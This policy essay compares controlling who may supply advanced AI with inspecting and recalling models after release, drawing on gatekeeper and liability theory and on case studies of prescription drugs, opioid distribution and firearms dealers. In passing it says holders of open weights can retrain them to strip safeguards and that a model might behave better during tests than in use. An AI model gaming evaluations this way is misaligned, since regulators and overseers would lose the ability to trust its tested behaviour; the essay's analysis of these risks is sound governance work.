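# Controlling Who Distributes Advanced AI, or Inspecting What Is Released

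## Two ways to govern a product: controlling who supplies it and checking what is supplied

Governments regulate products to limit the harm that goods and services do, and they use two approaches. One is channel control, in which a government decides who may sell, carry, host or receive a product. The other is post-market inspection, in which it lets the product go on sale, then tests or investigates it and orders the maker to fix or withdraw it if something is wrong. Both approaches are old, and most countries use both. Choosing between them is difficult for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because developers supply their models in several forms, and nobody can recall the copies of at least one of those forms.

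A cashier who asks for proof of age before selling beer is carrying out channel control, since the concern is who is buying the beer rather than any defect in it. A safety agency is carrying out post-market inspection when it takes a toy off a shop shelf, finds that a child could pull off a part and swallow it, and orders the importer to get the toy back. That last step, correcting or withdrawing copies already in use, is called a recall.

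Pre-market approval differs from both channel control and post-market inspection. It is a test that a product must pass before anyone may sell it, such as the certification a new type of airliner needs before it carries passengers. Approval is not channel control because it depends on the product, regardless of who buys it. Because it happens before the public uses the product, it can miss problems that appear only in use, which post-market inspection can catch. A product can also be subject to all three. A prescription medicine needs approval, reaches the patient through a pharmacist, and can be withdrawn for as long as it is sold.

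Channel control depends on gatekeepers, third parties such as pharmacists, exporters or app stores that can block misuse by refusing to supply. It fails through leakage, the share of unwanted use that is supplied anyway. One common route is diversion, in which a lawful buyer passes the product to somebody who was not allowed to have it, as when an older brother buys beer for a minor. Channel control does not change the product, so leaked beer is as strong as beer sold lawfully. Because inspection changes the product itself, it can protect people from users whom no gatekeeper would have identified as a risk, but only if the correction reaches the copies that could cause harm.

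With AI, it is hard to separate bad users, whom channel control is meant to exclude, from bad products, which inspection is meant to catch. When a model gives a fraudster competent help, one can blame the customer, whom the supplier should have turned away, or the model, whose safeguards should have refused. Both descriptions are accurate, so both approaches are worth considering.

### Who holds the model, and what can still change

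A trained AI model is essentially a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. The forms of supply differ mainly in who receives the file.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and customers send requests and get answers through an app, a website or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). After release, the provider can still change almost everything. It can retrain the model, add a filter, close an account, or switch the model off for everyone at once. It can also check customers' identities before supplying them, a practice banks call know-your-customer, and watch how they use the service. It cannot take back output it has already delivered. A customer who collects enough output can use it to train another model, a technique called distillation, and that new model sits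 on the customer's own machines.

Unpublished weights are a separate form of supply when the developer keeps the file off the public internet but gives copies to chosen recipients, such as a cloud company or a government agency that wants to run the model in its own building. The weights behind a hosted service are normally unpublished too, but the developer does not hand over the file. The recipients are few and the developer knows who they are, but it depends on them to correct the model. It can send a new version, require by contract that each recipient delete the old one, and sue any recipient that refuses. The contract does not bind someone who steals the weights.

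Open release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer may know how many downloads there were, but not who holds copies of copies. It can replace the file on its own page with a better one, but the old copies still work, and their holders can retrain them to remove their safeguards. If the developer recalls the model, it can only ask holders to stop using their copies.

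Something similar happened to ordinary software twenty years ago. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) described how American courts and legislators regulated the early internet with a light touch because they could act through convenient intermediaries, the businesses that carried, hosted or indexed other people's material. Newer file-sharing programs had no central website for a court to shut down. In the *Grokster* case of 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that distributed such software, but Zittrain noted that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of that kind of software. He expected regulators to press programmers next to write software that its author could recall or alter after a user had obtained it. Published weights have no such mechanism built in, because they are numbers that users run with software they control.

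A government that wants to control the supply of AI can choose where in the supply chain to do it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, list seven kinds of actor along that chain: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, firms that build applications on the models, supporting platforms, and end users. They hold that interventions further upstream are blunter, which makes sense, since a rule about chips affects everything the chips would be used for. They also warn of a tension between spreading control of AI widely and being able to enforce rules on it. Open release spreads control the most widely and makes rules the hardest to enforce.

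### Kraakman's conditions for enlisting a gatekeeper

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) gives the standard account of when gatekeepers are worth using. He asks when the law should penalise people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it, but who could have stopped it. He defines gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He had in mind the accountants and lawyers whose services a fraudulent company needs. Gatekeepers are attractive because they usually gain nothing from the misconduct, as Laidlaw (2010) points out in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, and may have information, resources or authority that the state lacks.

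Kraakman did not think this was always a good idea. He gave four conditions, which Zittrain quotes in full and which come to this:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or too weak.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
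4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

The first two conditions determine when a government needs to make others, such as shops, help enforce the law. If fining wrongdoers works, the government should rely on fines. If shops already turn the wrong customers away to protect their reputations, a new legal duty adds little but paperwork.

The third condition, on market alternatives, matters most for AI. A refusal is only effective if the person refused cannot go elsewhere. If nine of a town's ten shops check ages carefully, teenagers will soon learn to buy from the tenth. The strength of the control therefore depends on the laxest gatekeeper a wrongdoer can reach, much more than on the average diligence of the trade. Similarly, a hosted AI provider achieves little by banning an abusive customer if a rival provider or a downloadable model would do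 the job nearly as well.

The fourth condition is about what the gatekeeper has to know. Zittrain describes three roles that Kraakman distinguished. A whistleblower alerts the authorities to misconduct it detects. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who are bad in some simple, visible way. A chaperone has a long relationship with a client, monitors what the client does and influences it. These roles fit the forms of AI supply rather well. A provider of hosted access can be a chaperone, because the customer's requests pass through its machines. A developer who hands over unpublished weights is mostly a bouncer, because it can choose the recipient carefully but afterwards sees only what the recipient reports or the contract lets it audit. After an open release, the developer can play none of these roles, though a website that hosts the file can still refuse to carry it.

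How the law assigns blame also affects whether companies are willing to supervise what they distribute. Zittrain gives the example of two early online services. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe like a bookseller that had no reason to know a newsletter it carried might be defamatory, and CompuServe won. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy like a newspaper, liable for what its users posted, because Prodigy had advertised itself as family-friendly and had been screening messages. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to become more passive. A badly drafted duty on AI suppliers could likewise penalize firms for checking what they supply.

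Decades of research on financial markets have identified other weaknesses of gatekeepers. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, names three that scholars widely recognise: gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongs, they depend on fees from the clients they are supposed to police, and when several work on one transaction, there can be gaps between what each of them checks. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, collects objections to the usual defence of gatekeepers, which is that an auditor with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk its reputation for one. One client's fees can grow large enough to outweigh the rest, outsiders often cannot tell that a gatekeeper has failed, and a reputation for being accommodating may attract business.

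Langenbucher uses "AI gatekeepers" to mean auditors and certifiers, who vouch for a system's compliance with the law. The literature also uses the word for suppliers, who can refuse to provide a system. Her case against strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for auditors and certifiers partly applies to suppliers too. She expects gatekeepers facing strict liability to monitor far too much, because notions such as fairness have no settled technical definition and the laws are vague and still changing. For a supplier, monitoring too much would mean turning away lawful customers. Kraakman also considered this drawback, which he described as friction between gatekeepers and the innocent people they deal with.

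These ideas about gatekeepers are awkward to apply to a company that hosts its own model. Kraakman's and Laidlaw's gatekeepers stand outside the misconduct, but an AI provider both makes and sells the product, and it collects subscription fees from fraudsters and students alike. The dependence on clients that worries Tuch is therefore inherent in its business. But the provider controls supply more completely than any accountant does, because its customers cannot use that model without it.

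### Shavell's factors: rules beforehand or liability afterwards

Kraakman's conditions help to decide whether to put a duty on a third party, but not when the law should step in. The economist Steven Shavell addressed that question in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), comparing safety rules, which bind people before anything goes wrong, with liability, which makes them pay afterwards. The choice between them depends on four things: whether the public authority or the private party knows more about the risky activity, whether the party could pay in full for the harm it might do, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to administer.

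*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), a companion paper, shows which approach each of the first three factors favors. Because the regulator knows too little about the risk, its rules demand too much care from some firms and too little from others. Liability avoids this by leaving the choice of precautions to the firm, but it goes wrong when a firm expects to escape liability or to go bankrupt before paying.

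The threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make a firm take a worthwhile precaution. For example, a hypothetical firm with assets of $10 million runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, so a precaution that costs $500,000 and removes the risk is worth buying. But the firm can lose no more than its $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $100,000, and it will not spend $500,000 to avoid that. If there is also only an even chance that a victim could trace the harm and sue, the firm's expected loss falls to $50,000. A rule requiring the precaution would make the firm buy it, provided the regulator knew enough to write the rule.

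Shavell concluded that using rules and liability together is generally better than using either alone. He also thought it broadly sensible that, in practice, liability mostly governs the ordinary accidents that come before courts, while direct rules address serious hazards to health or the environment.

On cost, the fourth factor, Shavell (2012) later showed in a simplified model that liability for negligence has an inherent advantage, because courts examine only the cases in which harm occurred, while regulators have to check compliance whether or not anything has happened. If a thousand firms operate and ten of them cause an accident, a court has ten sets of facts to examine and can examine each more closely than an inspector could examine all thousand firms.

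Shavell's distinction between safety regulation and liability for harm does not line up exactly with the one between channel control and post-market inspection. Inspection comes after release but can still come before harm. An agency that tests toys bought at random from shops is enforcing a safety rule in Shavell's sense, while an agency that waits for a child to choke is much closer to a court judging negligence. Channel control can also take either form. A licence to sell is a rule set beforehand, and Kraakman's gatekeeper liability reaches a similar end by penalising a supplier who failed to refuse a sale.

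The factors are still useful for sorting AI cases. A developer generally knows more about its model than any ministry does, which favours liability. But liability is less suited to the worst harms, which could exceed even a large company's assets. Open release also weakens the case for it, because whoever misused the model may be one anonymous downloader among many and so hard to sue.

### A rough model of the harm left over

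A little arithmetic makes the comparison more concrete. The model here is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of the works above.

Let H be the total harm that a product would do over its life if nobody intervened, and suppose that the harm is spread evenly over that life, whose length is L. Under channel control, the only harm that remains comes from leakage. If q is the leakage, the harm left is

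H × q.

Inspection has to succeed at three things in a row. Someone must detect the fault, with probability d. The correction must then reach the copies in use, and r is the share that it can reach. And it comes only after a time T, by which point a fraction T/L of the harm has already happened. The harm left is

H × [1 − d × r × (1 − T/L)].

If H is 100 and leakage is 0.3, channel control leaves 30. Suppose that for an ordinary product, inspectors find the fault 80% of the time, the recall reaches 90% of copies, and the correction arrives a quarter of the way through the product's life. Inspection then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54 of H and leaves 46. The table adds two forms of AI supply.

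| Approach | d | r | T/L | Harm left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel control, with q = 0.3 | – | – | – | 30 |
| Inspection, ordinary product | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 46 |
| Inspection, hosted model | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 24 |
| Inspection, published weights | 0.8 | near 0 | any | about 100 |

The detection rate is the same in every inspection row, so the result varies from 24 to about 100 depending on whether the correction can reach the copies, and how soon. Inspection beats channel control when d × r × (1 − T/L) is greater than 1 − q, which is 0.7 here. The hosted model meets this condition only if the correction comes within the first eighth of its life. If inspectors caught fewer than seven faults in ten, even an immediate correction would not be enough, because the product of three fractions cannot exceed the smallest of them.

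Channel control achieves the 30 in the last row only if the government acts before the weights are published. After that there is nobody left to refuse, so q goes to 1 and channel control leaves 100 as well. The last row therefore doesn't show that channel control is the better method. Unpublished weights have no row because the result depends entirely on the recipients. If they all cooperate, r is close to 1, but a determined person with a single stolen copy could undo most of that.

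The stolen copy illustrates a weakness in r, which measures copies recalled rather than harm prevented. Parents who hear that a toy is dangerous want it out of the house, so a recall that reaches 90 per cent of toys probably prevents about 90 per cent of the remaining injuries. But people who misuse an AI model have good reason to keep the old version, and if they hold the 10 per cent of copies that a recall misses, the recall prevents no harm. Hosted models avoid this problem because the provider can change the only copy without its customers' consent.

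The result also depends on the assumption that harm is spread evenly. If all the harm fell in the first half of the ordinary product's life, the same inspection at the same speed would leave 64 instead of 46.

Both formulas leave out the cost of enforcement, which grows with the number of gates to watch under channel control and with the number of products to test under inspection. They also leave out lost lawful use, so a gate that refuses everybody has a q of zero and a perfect score, and a recall that withdraws a useful product scores as well as one that repairs it.

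The calculation also leaves out substitutes. The figure of 30 is right only if everyone whom the gatekeepers turn away gives up. If half of the blocked use moves to another product that does as much harm, 35 comes back and the total is 65. The same thing can happen after an inspection, when users of a corrected model switch to an uncorrected one. Kraakman's third condition, on the alternatives open to wrongdoers, addresses this problem and applies to inspectors as much as to gatekeepers.

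## Prescription medicines: licensed pharmacies and safety checks after approval

American law applies approval, distribution controls and inspection to the same prescription medicine. Congress introduced these controls over more than sixty years, starting with inspection. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, as Carpenter and Ezell recount in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the federal government could inspect medicines already on sale and remove them, but could not block new ones. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s, and since 1962 makers have also had to prove that a new drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs this system.

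The prescription requirement for drugs in the United States grew out of a labelling rule, according to the economist Sam Peltzman's *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?* (1987). A 1938 law required every drug to carry a label explaining to consumers how to use it safely, but did not mention prescriptions. The FDA then ruled that some drugs were too dangerous for any label to be adequate, and that shops could sell these only to people with a doctor's prescription. Congress wrote this distinction into law in the Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951.

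Opioids and other drugs with a high risk of misuse are subject to stricter distribution rules. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 created a closed system for these drugs, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) describes. Everyone who lawfully makes, distributes, prescribes or dispenses them must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and take reasonable steps to prevent them from being diverted to illegal use. Wholesale distributors, the companies that carry drugs from factories to pharmacies, must also report suspicious orders, meaning those that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart from a customer's normal pattern. The DEA oversees more than 1.73 million registrants.

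The FDA keeps checking the safety of medicines after it approves them. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a possible model for AI regulation, the agency collects reports of bad reactions from doctors, insurers and drug companies, and searches electronic health records for patterns that nobody has reported. If the FDA finds a problem, it can press for a new warning on the label or take the drug off the market.

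### Prescriptions and poisonings

Peltzman began to doubt that prescription rules make patients safer when he saw pharmacies in Santiago, Chile, advertising sales in their windows on drugs that Americans could get only from behind the counter. Many countries had prescription laws but did not enforce them. In *The Health Effects of Mandatory Prescriptions* (1987), he compared nine middle-income places that enforced the rules, including Argentina, Spain and Japan, with thirteen that did not, including Chile, Mexico and Thailand.

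Peltzman tested whether doctors' control over antibiotics saved lives by comparing deaths from infectious disease in countries that did and did not enforce prescription rules. After adjusting for income and other differences, he found no statistically significant gap. Before adjustment, the death rate in the enforcing countries was on average about a quarter of the rate in the others, but the enforcing countries were also richer. Death rates from poisoning were about the same in both groups, although richer countries normally have lower ones, and from this he estimated that enforcement had raised poisoning deaths by 50 to 100%.

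Peltzman's explanation is that enforcing prescription rules changes which drugs people take. People who treat themselves tend to be wary of strong drugs. If the law sends them to a doctor first, they may come home with something stronger than they would have bought on their own. Peltzman estimated that enforcement raised per-person consumption of prescription-type drugs by more than half. A doctor's advice makes a strong drug less dangerous, but the drug may still be more dangerous than the mild remedy the patient would otherwise have bought.

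The poisoning estimate is open to doubt. The raw death rates were equal, so the whole effect comes from adjusting for income and other differences across 22 places, and a poor adjustment could have produced it. Causation could also run the other way, if governments enforce the rules because they have a poisoning problem. Peltzman called the evidence crude and tentative. American history doesn't settle the question either. Accidental poisoning deaths had fallen by about two-thirds in the four decades before 1938, and by the mid-1970s the rate had more than doubled, but he attributed the rise mainly to the many powerful new drugs that appeared after the war. It is easier to accept his more modest finding, that he looked for a safety benefit from prescription rules and could not find one.

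### Cutting off an illegal market

Prescription rules deal mostly with people who want to get well. Methamphetamine producers are a harder test of channel control because they try to get around the rules. But they were vulnerable because the drug's key ingredients come from large-scale industrial plants and relatively few companies make them.

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of these ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next.

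| Outcome | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

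Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%, though the study found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime. These are very large effects for drug enforcement, and they faded quickly. If hospital admissions halved at once and then returned to their earlier level at a steady rate over the eighteen months, the operation would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions.

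Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of cold medicines that contain ingredients used to make methamphetamine, typically by limiting how much a customer could buy, asking for identification, and making shops keep a logbook and lock the products away. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the differences in timing between states to separate the effect of the laws from national trends. Police discovered 36% fewer illegal laboratories, and production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter. But the price did not rise, workplace and hospital drug tests showed no change in use, and drug arrests did not change.

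The likely reason is that users could get methamphetamine elsewhere. According to DEA estimates that Dobkin and colleagues cite, smaller domestic laboratories supplied only 35% of American consumption in 2004, and imports from Mexico increased around the time the laws came in. Congress had already passed four laws on these ingredients between 1988 and 2000, and after each one producers switched to sources that the law had left unregulated. Both responses are what Kraakman's condition about wrongdoers' alternatives would lead us to expect.

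The state laws still did some good by reducing the number of laboratories, which are toxic and prone to catch fire. But everyone who bought cold medicine bore part of the burden. The federal government was already spending about $9.8 billion on drug enforcement in fiscal 2010, compared with $3.7 billion on treatment and $1.5 billion on prevention.

### Distributors who were paid to keep supplying

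Opioid distribution failed in a different way, because the drugs passed through licensed companies at every step. By 2005 the DEA had concluded that it could not keep up by policing individual doctors and pharmacies, so it turned to the wholesale distributors. This seemed sensible because three companies, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, controlled about 85% of the drug supply. The agency could focus mainly on them instead of on more than a million doctors and pharmacies.

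These controls did not stop distributors from shipping very large numbers of opioids to small towns. The House Energy and Commerce Committee found that distributors sent 20.8 million opioid doses over ten years to pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 3,000 people. One pharmacy in Kermit, population 406, received nearly 9 million in two years, or about 30 a day for every resident. Many of the customers presumably came from out of town, but that should have worried suppliers too. Across the state, distributors shipped more than 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills between 2007 and 2012.

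The DEA repeatedly warned the distributors. From 2005 onwards its officials met several of them individually to show them what suspicious orders looked like, and the agency sent all registered distributors three letters about their duties. In 2007 and 2008 it reached settlements with all three of the largest companies, and two of the settlements included multi-million-dollar fines. The large shipments continued. From 2005 to 2016 the three companies sent more than 900 million doses of the two drugs to West Virginia, including more than 366 million from Cardinal Health.

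Much of this happened despite formal controls. Distributors set limits on what each pharmacy could order, then failed to enforce them or raised them without checking the pharmacy's reasons. Some reported excessive orders to the DEA only after shipping them. The committee warned that its case studies might not represent the companies' conduct more broadly. It also blamed the DEA, which had data showing that diversion in the state was getting worse.

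A distributor makes money by shipping, so it loses a sale whenever it refuses an order. When one distributor dropped a suspect pharmacy, others supplied it instead. The companies argued that they did not create the demand and only filled orders from licensed pharmacies for prescriptions that licensed doctors had written. A statement at a U.S. House of Representatives (2018) hearing described this defense in order to rebut it. The defense has some merit, because a distributor never meets the patient. But a distributor sees the total going to each pharmacy, which a doctor who writes one prescription does not, and it had a legal duty to look.

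The courts have not settled who should pay. Cabell County and the city of Huntington, in one of the worst-hit parts of West Virginia, sued the three distributors in 2017. On November 19, 2026, a federal judge held that they had not proved that the companies caused a public nuisance, a legal term for widespread damage to a community (Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*). It was the second time he had found for the distributors (Dickerson, 2026, *Faber again rules for distributors in Huntington, Cabell opioid case*). Other defendants have settled. In one of many deals in the national litigation, union health funds asked a judge to approve a $180 million settlement with CVS, Walgreens, Walmart and three drug companies (Law360, *Union Funds Seek Final OK For $180M In Opioid Deals*). Liability may deter future distributors, but it came years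 too late to affect these shipments.

Narrower controls can work better. Some states passed laws against "pill mills", clinics that hand out opioids freely, often directly to patients. Research described in Penn LDI's *Securing Abandoned Houses May Prevent Fatal Opioid Overdoses* found that these laws cut opioid shipments to practitioners by 74%. That is a large drop in the supply route the laws targeted, but it does not show that people took fewer opioids overall. Few states have adopted such laws, perhaps because physicians' organizations often oppose them.

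### What the FDA finds after approval

Monitoring drugs after approval involves much smaller numbers than monitoring pharmacies. The FDA approved 222 new drugs between 2001 and 2010, about 22 a year. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues, 2017) followed all of them until February 2017. The FDA took at least one significant safety action on 71 of the drugs (32%), and half of those 71 had their first within 4.2 years of approval. All of these drugs had already passed the clinical trials the FDA requires.

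Of the FDA's 123 actions, only 3 were withdrawals, its most drastic remedy. Another 61 were new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label), and 59 were public safety communications. Inspection of medicines therefore mostly means giving doctors new information and relying on them to prescribe differently, which works only because patients need a doctor to prescribe the drug. Later problems were about twice as common among drugs approved through the FDA's accelerated route, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market with earlier and less direct evidence that it works.

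Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, looked at 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and found later safety actions for 36 of them, or 69%, after a median of 2.2 years. This rate is much higher than in the earlier study, but it includes routine additions to the warnings section of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Without those, at most 12 of the 52 drugs would count, or 23%, over a shorter follow-up. More usefully, the newer study found that 12 of 13 drugs had a later safety action when the FDA had made safety analysis part of the follow-up studies it required, compared with 24 of 39 when it had not. Closer study probably finds more problems, although the FDA may also have asked for it where it already expected trouble.

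Drug makers do not always carry out the studies they promise. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further, according to figures cited by Carpenter and Ezell. The AI Now Institute attributes this weakness to the FDA having the most power over a company while the company is waiting for permission to sell. The power the FDA keeps after approval depends partly on drug makers wanting its goodwill, since they keep returning with new products.

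The painkiller Vioxx, sold in the United States from 1999 to 2004, shows why delay matters. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists it under its chemical name, rofecoxib, among the popular drugs that left the market because they harmed the heart. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller, and even a small added risk harms many people when a drug is popular. As a hypothetical example, if two million people use a drug each year and it gives one in 500 of them a heart attack, it causes 4,000 heart attacks a year and 20,000 in five years. Withdrawing it after one year would have prevented 16,000 of them.

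This can happen even when the recall itself works. Once pharmacies stop dispensing a drug, patients run out, and few would want to keep taking it. In the residual-harm model, r is close to 1 and nearly all the loss comes from T, the time before the correction.

### An "FDA for AI"

Several people have proposed regulating advanced AI in the same way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress in 2023 for an FDA-like regime that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment, and others have proposed licenses for developing models or running large datacenters. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many of these proposals rest on a vague metaphor. They define FDA-style regulation as a system in which the regulator requires tests and can veto a product based on the results. The veto gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly than they would for their own purposes.

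The AI Now Institute sees advantages in this. The maker would have to show that its product works and is safe, whereas now the public mostly has to show that a product has done harm. AI companies tend to prefer red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior, but red-teaming doesn't measure how well the product works, and the company usually chooses the tests.

The first objection to regulating AI models like drugs is that customers can retrain a model or connect it to other software after it is approved, and the result may be riskier than the version the regulator tested. A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients who all took the same thing. It is hard to say how much change to an AI model should count as a new product.

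It is also unclear what the tests would be. Drug regulators know many of the common harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have good statistics for estimating how often they will occur. Carpenter and Ezell found nothing comparable for the catastrophic risks of AI. They compare red-teaming, which covers only the dangers testers think of, to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

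Unapproved drugs are difficult to sell on any scale in the United States, partly because insurers pay only for drugs they recognize. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that datacenter operators might notice, but this helps enforcement less if training becomes cheaper or developers move to a country with weaker rules. Approval before sale may also come too late for AI, because a thief could copy and run a model that its developer had decided not to release, whereas a drug that fails its trials goes unused. Waiting for approval can even drive people towards worse products. Mulligan (2022) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that patients waiting for the FDA make heavy use of treatments outside its jurisdiction, some of them potentially unsafe or ineffective. Users waiting for an approved AI model could likewise turn to an unregulated one.

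These objections are serious, but some of them would have applied to drugs in 1906, when the science of clinical trials barely existed. Carpenter and Ezell think that lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, could teach regulators what they need to know. They also note that when Europe had laxer drug rules, it moved towards the American standard. But learning gradually works only if the early mistakes are survivable, and they acknowledge that the most severe AI risks might not allow it.

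Hidden risk applies to AI more clearly than the other features that make drug regulation work. If a third of new drugs are found to have significant problems even after years of clinical trials, a regulator should expect problems at least as often in AI models, which get much less testing and have many more uses. This is a strong reason to keep inspecting models after release, whatever checks come before it.

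Medicine's reliance on expert intermediaries carries over to AI only in part. A doctor examines the patient and can lose a license for prescribing badly, but AI has no established profession with that role. The nearest substitute is the company that hosts a model, but like the opioid distributors, it earns money by supplying its customers. Peltzman's explanation is also relevant, because customers who pass a check may use more powerful systems, with more confidence, than they would have chosen for themselves. And unlike a patient taking medicine, the customer is often not the person at risk. For example, an employer who buys a hiring system uses it on job applicants, who may not know it exists.

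Drugs also change less than AI models. The FDA can gather evidence about the same molecule for decades, so a delay of 4.2 years still leaves most of a successful drug's time on the market to correct a problem. A provider that replaces its AI model every year would have retired it long before then, and reports about the old version might not apply to the new one. AI inspectors would have to find problems within weeks or months, even in hosted models, which can be corrected quickly.

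The biggest difference between drugs and AI is that drugs depend on a physical supply. Every pill comes from a factory and is used up when someone takes it, so a distributor that stops shipping has an effect within weeks. Withdrawing hosted access to a model works in roughly the same way, but withdrawing published weights does not. The methamphetamine producers of 1995 took only about eighteen months to recover even though they needed fresh ingredients for every batch, and someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer.

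## Firearms: licensed dealers and guns printed from files

Guns, like opioids, reach American buyers through licensed sellers who must keep records and turn some customers away. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires anyone in the business of selling firearms to have a license from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). A gun dealer's task is narrower than a pharmacist's because there is no prescription to check. The dealer only has to find out whether the law forbids the customer to own a gun, for instance because of a felony conviction.

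An applicant for a license gives ATF fingerprints and a photograph and undergoes a background check and an interview, according to The Smoking Gun, a gun-control campaign site. Most dealers pay a fee of $200. ATF rarely turns anyone down. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 8,562 inspections of applicants, of which 14 ended in denial, though another 2,201 ended with the applicant abandoning or withdrawing the application.

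A licensed dealer runs the buyer's name through a national background-check system and records the sale. The system handled more than 10 million transactions between its start in November 1998 and the end of 1999, according to ATF's *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000). The FBI ran about half of those checks and blocked 89,836 sales, a little under 2% of the ones it checked.

If police later recover the gun at a crime scene, ATF traces it by serial number from the manufacturer to the shop, then uses the shop's sales record to identify the customer. Each business has 24 hours to answer. The trace stops at the first retail buyer. Federal law does not require private owners to record later sales, so ATF usually loses track of a gun that has changed hands. More than half of its trafficking investigations involved secondhand guns. In 1999, ATF could identify the first buyer for only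 about 40% of the guns that police asked about.

Of 648 ATF investigations between 1996 and 1998 into gun trafficking that involved juveniles and young people, 51% concerned straw purchasers, who deceive dealers by passing the background check and buying for someone else. Another 21% involved thefts from licensed dealers, and 6% involved dealers who were trafficking guns themselves. These are shares of cases rather than of guns, and one corrupt dealer can sell many guns.

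### Which dealers to inspect

ATF inspects dealers to see whether they make the checks and keep the records. Its inspectors read the dealer's books and do not test the guns, so the inspections enforce channel control and have little in common with a safety agency's tests on toys.

ATF counted 127,739 licensees in fiscal 2025, of whom 52,001 were dealers or pawnbrokers and most of the rest were collectors or manufacturers. Its 722 investigators carried out 8,472 compliance inspections that year. At that rate they would need about 15 years to inspect every licensee, or nine if they skipped the collectors. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) lists 857 investigators for the year before, and The Smoking Gun points out that the agency made 1,224 more inspections that year than in fiscal 2025. ATF's budget is about $1.6 billion, which also pays for its criminal investigations and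 its work on arson and explosives.

But ATF doesn't need to visit everybody, because in any one year police trace no guns at all to most dealers. Its report from 2000 gives the distribution for 1998, when there were 83,272 dealers and pawnbrokers:

| Crime guns traced to the dealer in 1998 | Number of dealers | Share of dealers | Share of traced guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 11,947 | 14.3% | 100% |
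| 10 or more | 1,020 | 1.2% | 57.4% |
| 25 or more | 332 | 0.4% | 39.6% |
| 50 or more | 132 | 0.2% | 27.2% |

At the 2025 rate, inspecting all 83,272 dealers would take nearly ten years. It would take about six weeks to inspect only the 1,020 who accounted for 57% of the guns traced to dealers still in business.

Dealer size explains some of this concentration. Everytown, a gun-control group, reports that 2.5% of dealers sell more than half of all guns in the United States, and a shop that sells thousands of guns will have some traced to it however careful it is. ATF stressed that a trace does not prove wrongdoing. A short time between sale and recovery is a better warning sign, and ATF suspects diversion when police recover a gun within three years of its sale. In 1998, 70 dealers had at least 50 traces each, more than half of them for guns recovered that soon after sale. Those dealers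 accounted for 16% of all the traces for which ATF knew the purchase date.

These figures are more than 25 years old, and newer ones are scarce because Congress has restricted the release of trace data. ATF still selects dealers in a similar way. According to Brady (2024), any dealer with at least 25 quickly traced guns in a year gets a letter requiring information about the used guns it acquires. Brady, a gun-control group, obtained the letters for 2022 and 2023 through a freedom-of-information request.

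ATF predicted in 2000 that stopping diversion from this small group of dealers would remove a significant part of the illegal market. That assumes straw purchasers would not go to another shop, and there are many others, just as a suspect pharmacy could turn to other distributors. ATF can use the trace data to decide where to send its inspectors, but the data probably overstate how much crime a visit would prevent.

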